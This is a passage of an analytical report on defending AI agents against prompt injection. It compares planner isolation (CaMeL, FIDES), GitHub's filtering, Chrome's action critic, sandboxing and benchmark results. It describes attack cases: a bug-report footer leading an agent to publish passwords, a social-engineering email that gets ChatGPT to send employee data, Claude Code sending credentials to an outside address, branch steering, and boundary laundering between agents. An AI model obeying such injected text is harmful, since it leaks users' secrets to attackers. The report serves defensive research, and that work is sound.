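In Microsoft's example, an agent that has read both a stranger's public issue and a private repository can no longer post publicly. An agent that works only in public repositories, or only in private ones, runs without interruption.

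The planner still reads the stranger's issue, so this feature removes permissions but doesn't isolate the planner. It covers only some of the tools in GitHub's MCP server and no tools from other makers. Microsoft gives no date for extending it or making it standard.

The labels are also coarse. GitHub's server marks everything from a public repository as untrusted and everything from a private one as trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's email into an issue in a private repository, the server marks the email as trusted too.

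### GitHub filters strangers' text by default

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which entered public preview on 11 June 2026, come closest to isolation by default. In public repositories, they remove strangers' text before the model sees it, unless the owner changes the setting. GitHub (2026) lists sorting issues, investigating failed tests and updating documentation among their uses.

A gateway between the agent and GitHub filters content by giving every issue, comment and pull request a trust level, based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has vetted it. The highest level, *merged*, covers changes that maintainers have accepted into the main version of the code. *Approved* covers content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, *unapproved* covers content from outside contributors, and *none* covers content from everyone else. Owners can also block individual users. GitHub sets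 the minimum level to *approved* in public repositories.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* compares this approach with that of FIDES. In both, software decides how to handle text based on its origin rather than its wording, so an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing the footer. FIDES can pass untrusted text to a quarantined reader, while the gateway discards it.

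The default setting blocks the bug report with the footer from reaching the agent. It also blocks honest reports from people outside the project, so it is of little use to an agent that sorts such reports. GitHub suggests lowering the minimum to *unapproved* for this work, which lets in contributors. But many people who report bugs have never contributed to the project. To read their reports, the agent needs the lowest setting, *none*, at which the gateway keeps out only blocked users.

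GitHub also lets a maintainer approve an individual issue by labeling it, or by giving it a thumbs-up if the owner has enabled that option. The agent then reads the whole issue. This protects the agent only if the maintainer notices the footer before approving it, and a busy maintainer might give a thumbs-up to a helpful bug report without reading to the end.

GitHub sets no minimum for workflows in private repositories. A minimum would not affect private content, because GitHub counts all of it as approved. But a workflow in a private repository that also reads issues from a public repository receives those issues unfiltered.

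The filter doesn't track what the agent does with secrets. GitHub Next says the gateway records which data came from private repositories but doesn't yet stop the agent from sending it elsewhere. In Noma's GitLost attack, a public issue led GitHub's workflow agent to publish private material. The filter can prevent such a leak only if the owner sets it high enough to keep the attacker's issue out.

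GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes further defaults for attacks that get past the filter. The workflows keep secrets away from the agent and don't let it write to GitHub directly. The agent proposes changes, and separate software limits their number, removes secrets and checks the content before anything goes out.

### Summaries and sub-agents

Some products shorten or restructure untrusted text before the planner reads it. Claude Code, for instance, summarises web search results instead of passing on the raw pages, and Anthropic says this reduces the risk from malicious websites. A summary may well drop an injected instruction, but may also repeat it, especially if the instruction is about what the summary should say. Unlike the planner in Willison's design, Claude's planner reads the summary. The measure applies only to web searches, so it wouldn't affect a bug report.

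A sub-agent is a second agent that the main agent starts for part of a job, such as reading a long document. Anthropic notes that a sub-agent can keep untrusted content away from the main agent by returning "structured facts rather than raw text".

Whether a sub-agent isolates the planner depends on the sub-agent's tools and the form of its answer. If the issue-sorting agent gives each new issue to a sub-agent that can open files and post comments, the attacker's footer can make the sub-agent publish the passwords even though the main agent never reads the footer.

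Taking those tools away from the sub-agent prevents that theft, but the sub-agent can still pass on the attack if it answers in free text. Its report might end with a claim that the maintainer has approved reading .env to diagnose the fault. The main agent, which has the tools, would read this before choosing its next action. Anthropic warns that the main agent may trust such a report more than an ordinary tool result because the report comes from another part of the same system.

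The sub-agent therefore has to lack dangerous tools, and software has to restrict its answer to fixed choices, as with a quarantined model. Telling the sub-agent to answer with a single word isn't enough, because the footer may contain instructions to do otherwise. A structured form doesn't help either if one of its fields accepts free text.

Documentation can make sub-agents sound safer than they are. LangChain describes sub-agents in Deep Agents as isolated by default, meaning that each starts with only a description of its task and doesn't receive the main agent's conversation. An injection can still reach the main agent through the results that a sub-agent sends back.

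### The action checker in Chrome

Google's agent for Chrome isolates a checker instead of the planner. The agent clicks and types on websites for the user, and the planner reads the pages the agent visits. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), writing for Chrome's security team, acknowledges that this makes the planner inherently vulnerable to injection.

Google therefore added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which doesn't read the pages. It receives a description of each action the planner proposes and vetoes any that doesn't serve the user's goal. Suppose a user asks for a T-shirt, and a product review contains an instruction to buy a gift card. The planner may follow the instruction and propose the purchase. The critic has the user's request but not the review's text, so it should veto the purchase. After a veto, the planner gets feedback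 and tries again, and it can return control to the user if it keeps failing.

Parker names the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations. Unlike in those designs, the attacker can still influence what the planner proposes, and a language model decides whether the action goes ahead. The critic is probably weakest when a harmful action resembles the task. For example, if a fake review persuades the planner to buy the T-shirt from a dishonest seller, the proposed purchase still appears to match the task.

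Chrome also restricts which websites the agent can use. In the full design, the agent may only read some sites, but may read and act on others. A separate component that hasn't seen any web content decides which sites are relevant to the task. The first version tracked only the sites the agent may act on.

Some of the other checks follow fixed rules. Chrome lets the agent open a model-written web address only if the address is already publicly known, since a made-up one could carry private data. It also asks the user before the agent visits a site listed as sensitive, such as a bank's. The planner cannot directly access stored passwords, and the agent is supposed to pause before it pays for something or sends a message.

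Google built these protections into the browser, so users don't have to configure them. The protections don't apply to agents that developers build with a framework, even if those agents browse the same websites.

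## Four views of why frameworks leave isolation out

Microsoft has built planner isolation into a framework, so it is possible, but people who work on agent security disagree about why it is still rare. Some think isolation should be the default and that vendors have put other work first. Others think it doesn't suit general-purpose agents. A third group thinks the choice belongs to whoever deploys the agent. A fourth would rather train models to resist injections and limit the damage from those that succeed, because they expect this to provide more safety for the same effort.

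A person or company can hold more than one of these views. Microsoft's researchers argue for isolation, while the company's documentation leaves the choice to developers. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich helped design CaMeL and later co-wrote a paper saying that designs like it give up what makes agents useful.

### Isolation should be the default

Security engineers judge a defence by the attacks it lets through. In his essay on the lethal trifecta, Willison says that catching 95% of attacks, as some vendors' filters supposedly do, is a failing grade in web security. An attacker who finds wording that gets through can keep using it.

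Microsoft's information-flow team, which developed FIDES, writes that security "can't depend solely on probabilistic mitigations", meaning defences that work only most of the time. The team's rule of thumb is that whatever an agent can do for its user, it can also do because of a model's mistake or an injection. By this rule, an issue-sorting agent that can read .env and post comments can also publish the passwords, even if its model would rarely do so.

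The usual alternatives to isolation reduce the risk of an attack but don't eliminate it. As Microsoft argued when it released FIDES, a warning in the prompt makes known attacks less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that new ones will fail. Cleaning up the input loses information, and developers have to keep changing how they do it as attackers adapt. Monitoring detects damage after it has happened.

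Three of CaMeL's designers, Edoardo Debenedetti, Daniel Fabian and Tramèr, also worked on the design patterns paper with Beurer-Kellner and others. The paper gives a reason to doubt that training will solve the problem: after more than a decade of trying, researchers still haven't stopped specially altered pictures from fooling image recognition models. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think careful design may make an agent secure as a whole, even if the model inside it remains vulnerable.

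Many products ask the user to approve risky actions. Microsoft's team objects that this scales poorly, makes people less vigilant and takes away the autonomy that makes agents useful. Software that tracks where data came from and who may see it can ask only when something important is about to change, such as when a message would reveal information to a new person. It can also show the user which part of the message came from an untrusted source. By this argument, a well-protected agent could interrupt the user less often than an ordinary one.

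Labels can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In one of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco has also written to Alex, and is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, the label on its reply lists only the people who may read both:

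{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore stops the agent from answering Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into the first email, the reply could have gone out without a check. An injection filter would have found nothing wrong with either email. This check relies on labels rather than on planner isolation itself, but FIDES provides both.

Supporters of isolation can also argue that it needs little new technology. MCP messages have a field for extra information, which Microsoft's team uses to carry labels, and software that doesn't understand the labels still works. MCP also lets a tool's maker indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether it reaches the outside world and whether it can destroy anything. A framework could derive cautious labels from these hints. It could treat everything from an outside source as untrusted and everything from a tool that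 requires a login as private. Developers would then start with overly strict labels and relax them, instead of starting with none.

If all this works, the most likely remaining explanation is that framework makers have chosen to work on other things. But Microsoft hasn't made isolation the default even in its own framework, and the CaMeL paper and Willison both express reservations about how much effort security policies require from people.

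### General-purpose agents can't plan ahead

CaMeL needs a complete plan before the agent reads any untrusted input. This is easy for some requests. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a named file, the plan is to read the file and send the money. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that the usual benchmarks consist mostly of such requests, and that a defence can do well on them just by making the agent stick to its first plan.

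AgentDyn introduces a benchmark of the same name, built from shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks in which the agent discovers some of the steps along the way. For example, a shop's checkout page may contain an instruction to log in first, and the login may require a code that the shop has just emailed. The user's original request didn't include the mailbox, so a plan written at the start wouldn't include opening it.

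The checkout page also shows why an agent can't ignore all outside instructions. Li and colleagues argue that most instructions an agent finds in other people's text are harmless, and many help it finish the job. Whether to follow one depends on the context. For example, an instruction in a website's official controls deserves more trust than the same words in a customer review.

The issue-sorting agent faces a similar problem if the maintainer asks it to fix a bug instead of just sorting reports. An honest reporter might write that the fault appears only after running a certain command, and a programmer would run that command to reproduce it. The attacker's footer is also an instruction from a stranger, so a rule based only on who wrote the text must either let both the command and the footer influence the agent's actions or block both.

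Li and colleagues found that defences which fix the tools or the program at the start tend to fail on such tasks. One defence selects the tools the request seems to need and disables the rest, including some that turn out to be essential later. CaMeL, which uses a fixed program, completed none of the benchmark's tasks. About four-fifths of the recent research that Li and colleagues surveyed focuses on defences, but they consider almost none of those defences ready for practical use. If they are right, framework makers have good reason to wait before adopting one.

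Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) reach a similar judgement in *Learning to Inject*, for which they trained a model to write injections. They acknowledge that their method doesn't apply to agents that commit to a plan before reading untrusted text. But they say such designs "sacrifice the flexibility that makes LLM agents useful in practice", and they regard agents that reason over untrusted text as the more realistic target. Tramèr helped design CaMeL, which gives the remark some weight, but it is a brief comment in a paper about attacks, and they didn't test it.

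Companies that test agents seem to run into the same difficulty. McKerchar says that pilot projects have failed because the agents were too constrained to be useful, and that the risk of data theft comes with having an agent that can read private data, understand outside information and act.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues share the doubts about general-purpose agents, but they conclude that people should build agents for a single application, with clear boundaries between trusted and untrusted data. A project could follow this advice by using one agent only to categorize issues and another to fix bugs that a maintainer describes.

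Framework makers have tended to pursue general-purpose agents instead. LangChain says it began Deep Agents largely to find out what made Claude Code general-purpose, and to take that further. A company with this goal can agree with everything Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say about security and still not want their solution.

The argument from open-ended tasks is strongest against plans fixed in advance. Li and colleagues didn't test FIDES, which doesn't need such a plan, so their results don't show how well it would handle a login code that arrives halfway through a purchase.

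### The deployer should choose

The maker of a framework can't know what people will build with it. One developer may use it for a prototype that summarises their own notes, and another for a service that handles thousands of customers' records. In its guide to deploying agents, Anthropic similarly compares a programmer who runs Claude Code on a laptop with a company that processes data for many customers on shared systems. Because their needs differ, Anthropic describes a range of protections, and readers choose the ones that suit them.

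Microsoft calls agent security "a shared responsibility". Its framework supplies the parts, and developers have to validate inputs, secure data flows and configure tools for their own situation.

A single default might not suit everyone. Microsoft says developers can do without FIDES if their agents take only trusted input or can't take harmful actions, since an injection then poses little risk. It also says someone building a prototype can add FIDES later without changing the tools. Isolation by default would burden these developers with protection they don't need yet.

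Shruti Tople, who co-wrote the post in which Microsoft gave this advice, also helped design FIDES, so the advice doesn't come from people who doubt the value of isolation.

LangChain takes a firmer position in its rules for reporting security flaws. It says frameworks are "not designed to protect against a model being manipulated through its inputs", so a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability only if the attacker uses it to exploit a fault in the framework's code. Suppose someone builds the issue-sorting agent with LangChain, and the model follows the instructions in the footer and posts the contents of .env. If the developer allowed the agent to read that file, LangChain's software has worked as intended. If the developer blocked access but a bug in LangChain's code let the agent read the file anyway, that would count as a vulnerability.

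LangChain expects developers to prepare for manipulated models in other ways. In its *Security policy*, it tells them to assume that an agent may use its access in any way its permissions allow, such as deleting data if its database password permits that. It recommends narrow permissions, read-only access and sandboxes, preferably in combination, and suggests that developers consult their company's security team. The policy gives three examples of what can go wrong. In each, the user asks the agent to do something harmful, and no text from a stranger is involved.

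Kennedy (2026), a member of LangChain's GitHub organisation, wrote a draft threat model for Deep Agents that lists possible attacks and who is responsible for preventing them. Kennedy placed prompt injection outside the project's responsibility because the project controls neither the model's behaviour nor the hostile text that users expose it to. The project's responsibility would go no further than asking a person to approve dangerous actions. A reviewer asked why the draft excluded injection when it can affect so many other components. Kennedy replied that developers may use any model they like, so LangChain can't guarantee how accurate or safe the model will be.

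The reply explains why LangChain won't vouch for the model, but planner isolation is meant to work with any model the developer picks. Kennedy also accepts that the framework can stop an action before it runs. At that point, software could also check whether the action depends on untrusted input.

A better argument for leaving the choice to deployers is that such a check needs information only they have. LangChain has no information about whether a company's customer database contains notes written by staff or text that customers typed into a web form, or about who in the company may see which records. A check based on wrong assumptions lets attacks through or blocks ordinary work.

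Kennedy thinks the argument applies less to finished products than to libraries. A library has to allow for many uses, including dangerous ones, but a product such as LangChain's command-line agent should be secure in most cases. The makers of such agents choose many of the tools themselves, so they know more about where the data comes from. GitHub, for example, can look up whether the author of an issue belongs to the project.

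A framework must also have a default. If isolation is off by default, the framework's maker has in effect decided against it for every developer who never looks at the security settings. The argument for leaving it off therefore assumes that developers who need isolation will realise they need it and be able to set it up.

### Harden the model and contain the damage

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends that developers give an agent the controls they would put on a person doing the same job. For example, a customer-support worker who can issue refunds will sometimes believe a false story, so the company limits how much any customer can receive and uses software to flag suspicious emails.

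OpenAI bases this comparison on how attacks have changed. Early injections could be plain commands, for example in a Wikipedia article, and models often obeyed them. As models improved, attackers turned to social engineering, which means deceiving someone into cooperating. In 2025 outside researchers showed OpenAI an email that looked like a routine follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. It asked the reader to finalise job descriptions and check budgets, but also claimed that the reader's AI assistant was fully authorised to retrieve employee profiles and submit the details to a compliance system. When a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process, the attack worked in half of the tests.

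A filter would have trouble with this email because nothing in it is obviously hostile. To catch it, the filter would have to identify the compliance system as made up. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

OpenAI therefore trains its models to resist manipulation and also limits what a deceived model can do. It looks for combinations of a *source*, a way for an attacker to influence the agent (such as an email), and a *sink*, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances (such as opening a web address). OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the trained model refuses. For the rest, Safe Url is meant to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action and tells the agent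 to find another way.

Like FIDES, Safe Url checks outgoing information. But unlike an isolated planner, ChatGPT's model still reads the email before deciding what to do. OpenAI accepts that the email will sometimes deceive the model and tries to keep the consequences tolerable.

The comparison with support staff has a weakness. A story that deceives one employee may not deceive the next, but an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people who use the same model. A limit per customer would then cap each customer's loss but not the total.

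Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. In May 2026 it said that training and other safeguards had steadily reduced the likelihood, but that the possible damage kept growing as agents gained more access. Anthropic considers its defences inside the model strong, but says they aren't enough on their own because they will never work every time.

The best argument for putting containment first, as Anthropic does, is that containment doesn't depend on the cause of the failure. Anthropic lists three kinds of risk: users who ask for something harmful, models that do harm nobody asked for, and outside attackers. Planner isolation deals only with attackers who act through untrusted text. If a password never enters the sandbox, an agent inside can't leak it in any of the three cases.

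Anthropic gives an example from an internal exercise in February 2026, in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like ordinary task instructions, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in almost every trial. An isolated planner could have done the same, because the instructions came from the user, whom it is supposed to obey.

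Labels might have helped, depending on the policy. If the credentials file had a label that allowed only the employee to read it, a strict policy would have blocked the message. But Microsoft's sample policy for sending chat messages allows any request from a trusted conversation, and this request came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have reliably prevented the theft.

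McKerchar reaches a similar conclusion from the history of computer security. About a decade ago, security teams began to assume that some malicious software would get in, and concentrated on limiting its spread instead of trying to keep all of it out. McKerchar applies the same approach to agents, advising that developers assume attackers will take over the model.

Unlike OpenAI, McKerchar puts little trust in attempts to prevent injection, because attackers who adapt to a defence reliably get past it. McKerchar calls CaMeL and the dual LLM pattern promising, but says companies can't wait for harnesses to adopt them. Security teams can put McKerchar's measures in place within one to six months, partly with network and monitoring tools they already have. McKerchar addresses what to do until isolation becomes available, and doesn't explain why framework makers haven't added it.

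LangChain combines containment with the idea that deployers should choose. Writing for LangChain, which sells sandboxes for agents, Verma (2026) says in *How to Choose the Right Sandbox for Your Agent* that nothing reliably prevents prompt injection and that most agents probably meet all three conditions of the lethal trifecta. A sandbox can reduce the agent's access to private data and outside networks until the remaining risk is small enough for the deployer's team to manage.

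McKerchar acknowledges that containing an agent in a sandbox doesn't prevent misuse of the tools and passwords it needs for its work. Tighter restrictions also limit what the agent can do. An agent that can reach only a short list of approved websites can't research an unfamiliar problem, and the list needs constant maintenance. Anyone who rejects isolation because it makes agents less flexible would have to count these limits against containment too.

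### Four questions of fact

This disagreement is partly about values, such as who should be responsible when an agent leaks a customer's data, but much of it depends on four questions that experiments can help answer.

- **Task fit:** How much of the work that people give to agents can an isolated planner do? The answer depends on how often the right next step comes from a stranger's text, as it does when a checkout page asks for a login.
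- **Running cost:** How much time and money does isolation add to each task? A quarantined model means extra calls, although it can be a cheaper model, and hiding long texts from the planner saves some of the planner's work.
- **Developer effort:** How much work does it take to label data, write policies and deal with legitimate actions that the software blocks? Even researchers can find this too much. *AutoDojo* (2026), which introduces a system for generating test attacks, omits CaMeL from its tests on AgentDyn because each group of tasks would have needed extensive policies of its own.
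- **Added protection:** How many harmful attacks would isolation stop that a well-trained model in a good sandbox would not?

Each view needs different answers:

| View | Task fit | Running cost | Developer effort | Added protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation should be the default | Isolated agents can do most of what people want | Low enough to pay on nearly every task | Ready-made labels and policies suit most tools | Substantial, even with hardening and containment |
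| General-purpose agents can't plan ahead | Isolated agents fail at many ordinary tasks | Any answer | Any answer | Any answer |
| The deployer should choose | Good for some agents and poor for others | Worth paying only for some agents | Manageable, but only for someone who knows the data | Depends on the agent's data and tools |
| Harden the model and contain the damage | Any answer | No cheaper than hardening and containment | Greater than for containment | Small |

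The case for isolation by default is the hardest to make, because an unfavourable answer to any of the four questions would weaken it. If isolated agents can't do the work, their cost and security hardly matter. Offering isolation as an option is easier to justify, because it only has to work well for some agents and give them protection they couldn't get more easily another way.

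## Whether real tasks can be planned before the data is read

Paying a named bill takes two steps, and an isolated planner can write both at once. It doesn't need the amount or the account number, because the quarantined model can extract them.

Buying a desk lamp from a shop that emails a login code at the checkout is harder to plan in advance. An isolated planner never sees the shop's request for the code, so the program it writes has no step that opens the mailbox, and the purchase fails.

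The planner is missing only two facts, that the shop requires a code and that the code is in the mailbox. It doesn't need to see the page or the code. The original plan could have included a step for such a request. Otherwise, the user could supply the missing facts, or the quarantined model could select "needs an emailed code" from a short list of possible obstacles. As a last resort, the planner could read the page and give up some of its permissions. How well isolation suits real tasks depends on how often one of these options is enough.

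### Tasks that depend on the data

Costa and colleagues give a formal definition of the difference between the bill and the lamp. A task consists of a request, a set of tools and a set *D* of states that the user's data might be in. For each state *d*, let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete the task. The task is data-independent if some sequence works in every state:

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, where the intersection runs over all *d* in *D*.

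Paying a bill is data-independent, because an agent can plan to read the file and send the money whatever the amount is. Buying a lamp is data-dependent, because the steps change if the shop asks for a code.

A program can still cover both shops if it has a branch for each. The definition therefore shows where a plain list of steps fails, but planning is still possible well beyond that point. A program with branches fails only when the right action is one the planner didn't provide for.

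Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by hand. Their percentages correspond to 77 data-independent tasks and 20 data-dependent ones. Of the data-independent tasks, 51 need a quarantined model to read something. Of the data-dependent tasks, 16 are in Banking and Slack. Li and colleagues instead counted the tasks that require the agent to plan as it goes, and found only six.

### AgentDyn

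AgentDyn, which Li and colleagues released in February 2026, has 60 user tasks, 20 each for shopping, GitHub and daily life. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in its setting (nine, nine and ten, respectively) gives 560 attack cases.

Every user task in AgentDyn had to meet three requirements. The task must require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds. The agent must be unable to finish without encountering at least one helpful instruction from someone other than the user. The task must also be longer and more varied than those in earlier benchmarks. On average, an AgentDyn task takes 7.1 steps across 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications in AgentDojo.

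The surprises come from ordinary software. A bank requires an emailed passcode for payments over $500. GitHub rejects an upload because someone else has changed the code, and returns instructions to fetch the changes first or overwrite them. A shop sends an invoice to the user's inbox while the agent is working.

On AgentDyn's websites, Li and colleagues also restricted injections to advertisements. In AgentDojo, an injection can appear in the main text of a harmless person's own website, which they consider unrealistic.

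The table gives the percentage of the 60 tasks that agents completed when not under attack. DRIFT and Progent are defences that let an agent's permissions change during a task.

| Model | No defence | DRIFT | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 | 30 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 37 | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 62 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 28 | 17 | 0 |

With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 38% of the time against the undefended agent, 0.8% under DRIFT, 1.7% under Progent and 0% under CaMeL. CaMeL also completed no tasks, so its 0% means little here.

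### Why DRIFT and Progent lose tasks

*DRIFT* (2025) describes a defence that begins with a plan but can depart from it. A model reads the user's request and writes the expected sequence of tool calls, with a checklist for the values passed to them. If the agent strays from the sequence, a validator model checks the departure. Another component searches the agent's memory for instructions that conflict with the request and removes them.

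The expected sequence for buying a lamp wouldn't include opening the mailbox, so the validator would have to approve that step as a legitimate part of the purchase. Li and colleagues found that the validator lets DRIFT complete some tasks that CaMeL can't, but DRIFT still depends too heavily on its first plan. Three of them (Hao Li, Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao) also designed DRIFT, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

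*Progent* (2025) describes a defence that uses permissions instead of a plan. Rules allow or forbid each tool, sometimes only for certain arguments. A model can write these rules from the user's request, so the agent starts with only the tools it seems to need. After a tool returns a result, a model checks whether the rules need updating and, if so, rewrites them.

For the agent to buy the lamp, Progent's model would have to grant it access to the mailbox after reading the shop's reply. AgentDyn gives the agent an average of 33 tools per task, and Li and colleagues found that Progent struggles to assign the right permissions among so many. Its mistakes accumulate over a long task until it has blocked almost every useful tool.

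Neither defence gives the same guarantee as planner isolation, because both let a model decide to expand what the agent may do. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that hostile text in a tool result could lead Progent to relax its rules. An attacker who writes that verification requires the .env file is asking for the same kind of exception as the shop, so a model that is stricter about such exceptions will also refuse more honest requests.

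### What the zero measures

CaMeL's score follows almost directly from AgentDyn's first rule, because if every task requires a change of plan, an agent that can't change its plan will fail nearly all of them. Let *s* be the share of a person's tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, and *u* the share of the remaining tasks that the isolated agent completes. The agent's overall utility is then (1 − *s*)*u*. AgentDyn sets *s* close to 1. In AgentDojo, *s* is about 0.06 by Li and colleagues' count and 0.21 by Costa and colleagues'. The second figure is an upper bound because a fixed plan with branches can handle some data-dependent tasks.

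Li and colleagues also told agents to complete every task without asking the user for confirmation. Agents had often stopped to ask when something unexpected came up, such as having to fetch a code from the mailbox, and this lowered their scores. The instruction ruled out one of the safest ways for an isolated planner to recover. The user could reply that the code is in the mailbox, and the planner could write a new program from that trusted answer. Whether users would put up with such questions depends on how often they come up.

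A cautious assistant might refuse some of the helpful instructions. In one shopping scenario, an email from Bob recommends a website that gives discount coupons to anyone who enters their shopping account's email address. In another, Alice emails her username and password and asks the user to buy her a light bulb. Both messages are genuine in the benchmark, but an attacker could send the same text.

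The age of the models makes little difference to CaMeL's result, because even a better model can't use information it never receives. Li and colleagues based their main comparison on older models such as GPT-4o because newer ones had probably been trained on the standard attack the study used. Their appendix includes newer models, and CaMeL scored zero with all twelve.

The zero therefore reflects a real limit of fixed plans, but it doesn't measure how often real tasks hit it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), by Wang, Li and colleagues, comes closer to a general claim. It surveys 41 defences published by October 2025 and judges that 34 can't support context-dependent tasks unaided, though some of them can with a person's help. In these tasks, the agent must decide what to do based on what it observes. The survey lists FIDES, DRIFT and Progent among the defences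 that support such tasks unaided, and CaMeL among those that don't.

This count is based on the defences' designs, and test results don't always match it. GPT-4o completed 55% of the tasks in AgentDyn with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model treats it with caution. That was slightly more than it completed without spotlighting, although the survey lists spotlighting among the defences that can't support these tasks. Progent is supposed to support them, but an agent using it completed fewer than 30% of Wang and colleagues' own context-dependent tasks.

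Wang and colleagues say that context-dependent tasks, such as following a configuration file, are widespread in real work, but they don't estimate what share of tasks are like this. All the counts so far describe tasks that researchers chose for a test. A company could get a more useful figure by checking its own agents' logs for how often an agent used a tool that nobody could have predicted from the request.

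### Preparing branches in advance

People who shop online expect to be asked for a code now and then, and a planner could expect it too. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how far such foresight can go with computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing. These agents normally look at a new screenshot before each action, which would seem to rule out planning before seeing the screen.

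Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a complete program in advance, with branches for the states the screen might be in. A quarantined vision model first describes the screen. A second quarantined call checks whether the description meets a condition the planner wrote, such as a cookie banner being visible, and returns true or false. The interpreter then follows the matching branch and clicks or types.

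The planner's standing instructions include routines for common situations, such as dismissing a cookie banner or recovering from a failed click, so the planner can focus on the particular task. The resulting programs average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 and 4 for CaMeL's AgentDojo programs. About half of the plan consists of fallbacks that a given run never uses.

They tested the design on OSWorld, a set of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Their main result is that isolation retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure comes from the 109 tasks in Claude Sonnet 4.5's set. The isolated agent completed 62 of them with five attempts at each, and 31, or 28%, with one. Extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify the successful one, and an agent trying to buy a lamp may already have paid for the wrong one in a failed attempt.

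UI-TARS, a small open model, had a success rate of 29% with isolation and 24% without it, but the isolated version had three attempts at each task and used plans written by a frontier model. With a single attempt, it completed 51 of the 339 tasks that software could score, while the ordinary agent's published percentage works out to 60 tasks.

On a set of 60 tasks, the isolated agent completed 35 within three attempts with the instructions on branching and 11 without them. The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of vision model. Foerster and colleagues therefore expect isolated agents to improve as models get better at reasoning. They also conclude that OSWorld depends less on live reactions than people had assumed.

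Their result suggests another explanation for CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn. Li and colleagues ran CaMeL from its published code, without routines for handling emailed codes or conflicting uploads. Many of AgentDyn's surprises are of this familiar kind, so a planner warned about them might complete some of the tasks. Testing CaMeL with such routines would show how much of its failure comes from not anticipating these surprises.

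Branches make a plan less secure. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The agent's program included a step for closing cookie banners, the vision model returned the position of the fake one, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's website. They call this *branch steering* because the attacker chooses which of the prepared actions the agent takes and where it clicks.

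CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here. A policy can check whether an email address came from a stranger, but it can't judge a click from screen coordinates alone, because the effect depends on what is displayed there. Foerster and colleagues tried two other checks. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code caught the fake banner in some advertisements but not in others. They also asked a second model to confirm the click, but this failed against advertisements with subtly altered pixels, even at a setting strict enough to block many legitimate actions.

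### Showing the planner a little

FIDES decides one action at a time, so its planner could in principle react to the shop's reply. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version of FIDES on 60 of the OSWorld tasks. It completed 20 in one attempt and 40 within five, while CaMeL completed 25 in one attempt and 39 within five. Planning line by line used far more tokens with no clear gain, probably because the planner learned little between lines.

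The benefit of planning late depends on what the planner is allowed to see. If the request for a code comes from the shop's own software, and the shop is a trusted source, FIDES lets the planner read the request and open the mailbox. This works only if the labels separate the shop's messages from the advertisements and reviews on the same page. If the whole page has one label, a single advertisement makes all of it untrusted.

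When the text it needs is untrusted, the planner can request a restricted answer from a quarantined model. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The quarantined model processes the emails and outputs yes or no. The planner reads that output and, if it is yes, has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it.

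An agent that answers email could use a longer list, with choices such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the message. For the lamp, the list could contain the usual obstacles at a checkout. An attacker who controls part of the page could then send the agent to the mailbox for no reason, but couldn't add an action to the list.

Such lists blur the line between planning in advance and planning during the task. Someone still has to think of the obstacles beforehand, but needn't write a full program for each one. If an obstacle isn't on the list, the planner can still read the page's text, but doing so on a shopping site would probably remove its permission to pay, which it needs.

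### Dividing the work among several agents

Developers often have one agent delegate parts of a task to others, and each agent writes its plan only when another agent calls it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that planning this late can undo the isolation, even though more is known by then.

In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A coordinating agent gets the data from a database agent, has the quarantined model summarise it, and uses a notification agent to send the summary. All three agents run CaMeL. The database contains an attacker's hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address.

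The instruction doesn't affect the database agent or the coordinator, because neither planner reads the data. But the coordinator's program inserts the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats the message as its user's request, so its planner reads the hidden instruction and adds a line that sends the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next.

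They prove that the problem is general for agents arranged in a tree, where each agent receives instructions from a single parent. The proof assumes that agents can call any of their tools and can use the result of one call in the next. Suppose one agent has a tool that returns untrusted data. If the agent has a child, some request will make it put that data into the child's instructions. If it has a parent, some request will make it return the data to the parent, which then calls it again with instructions based on the data. In both cases, an agent plans from untrusted data, even though each agent would be safe by itself.

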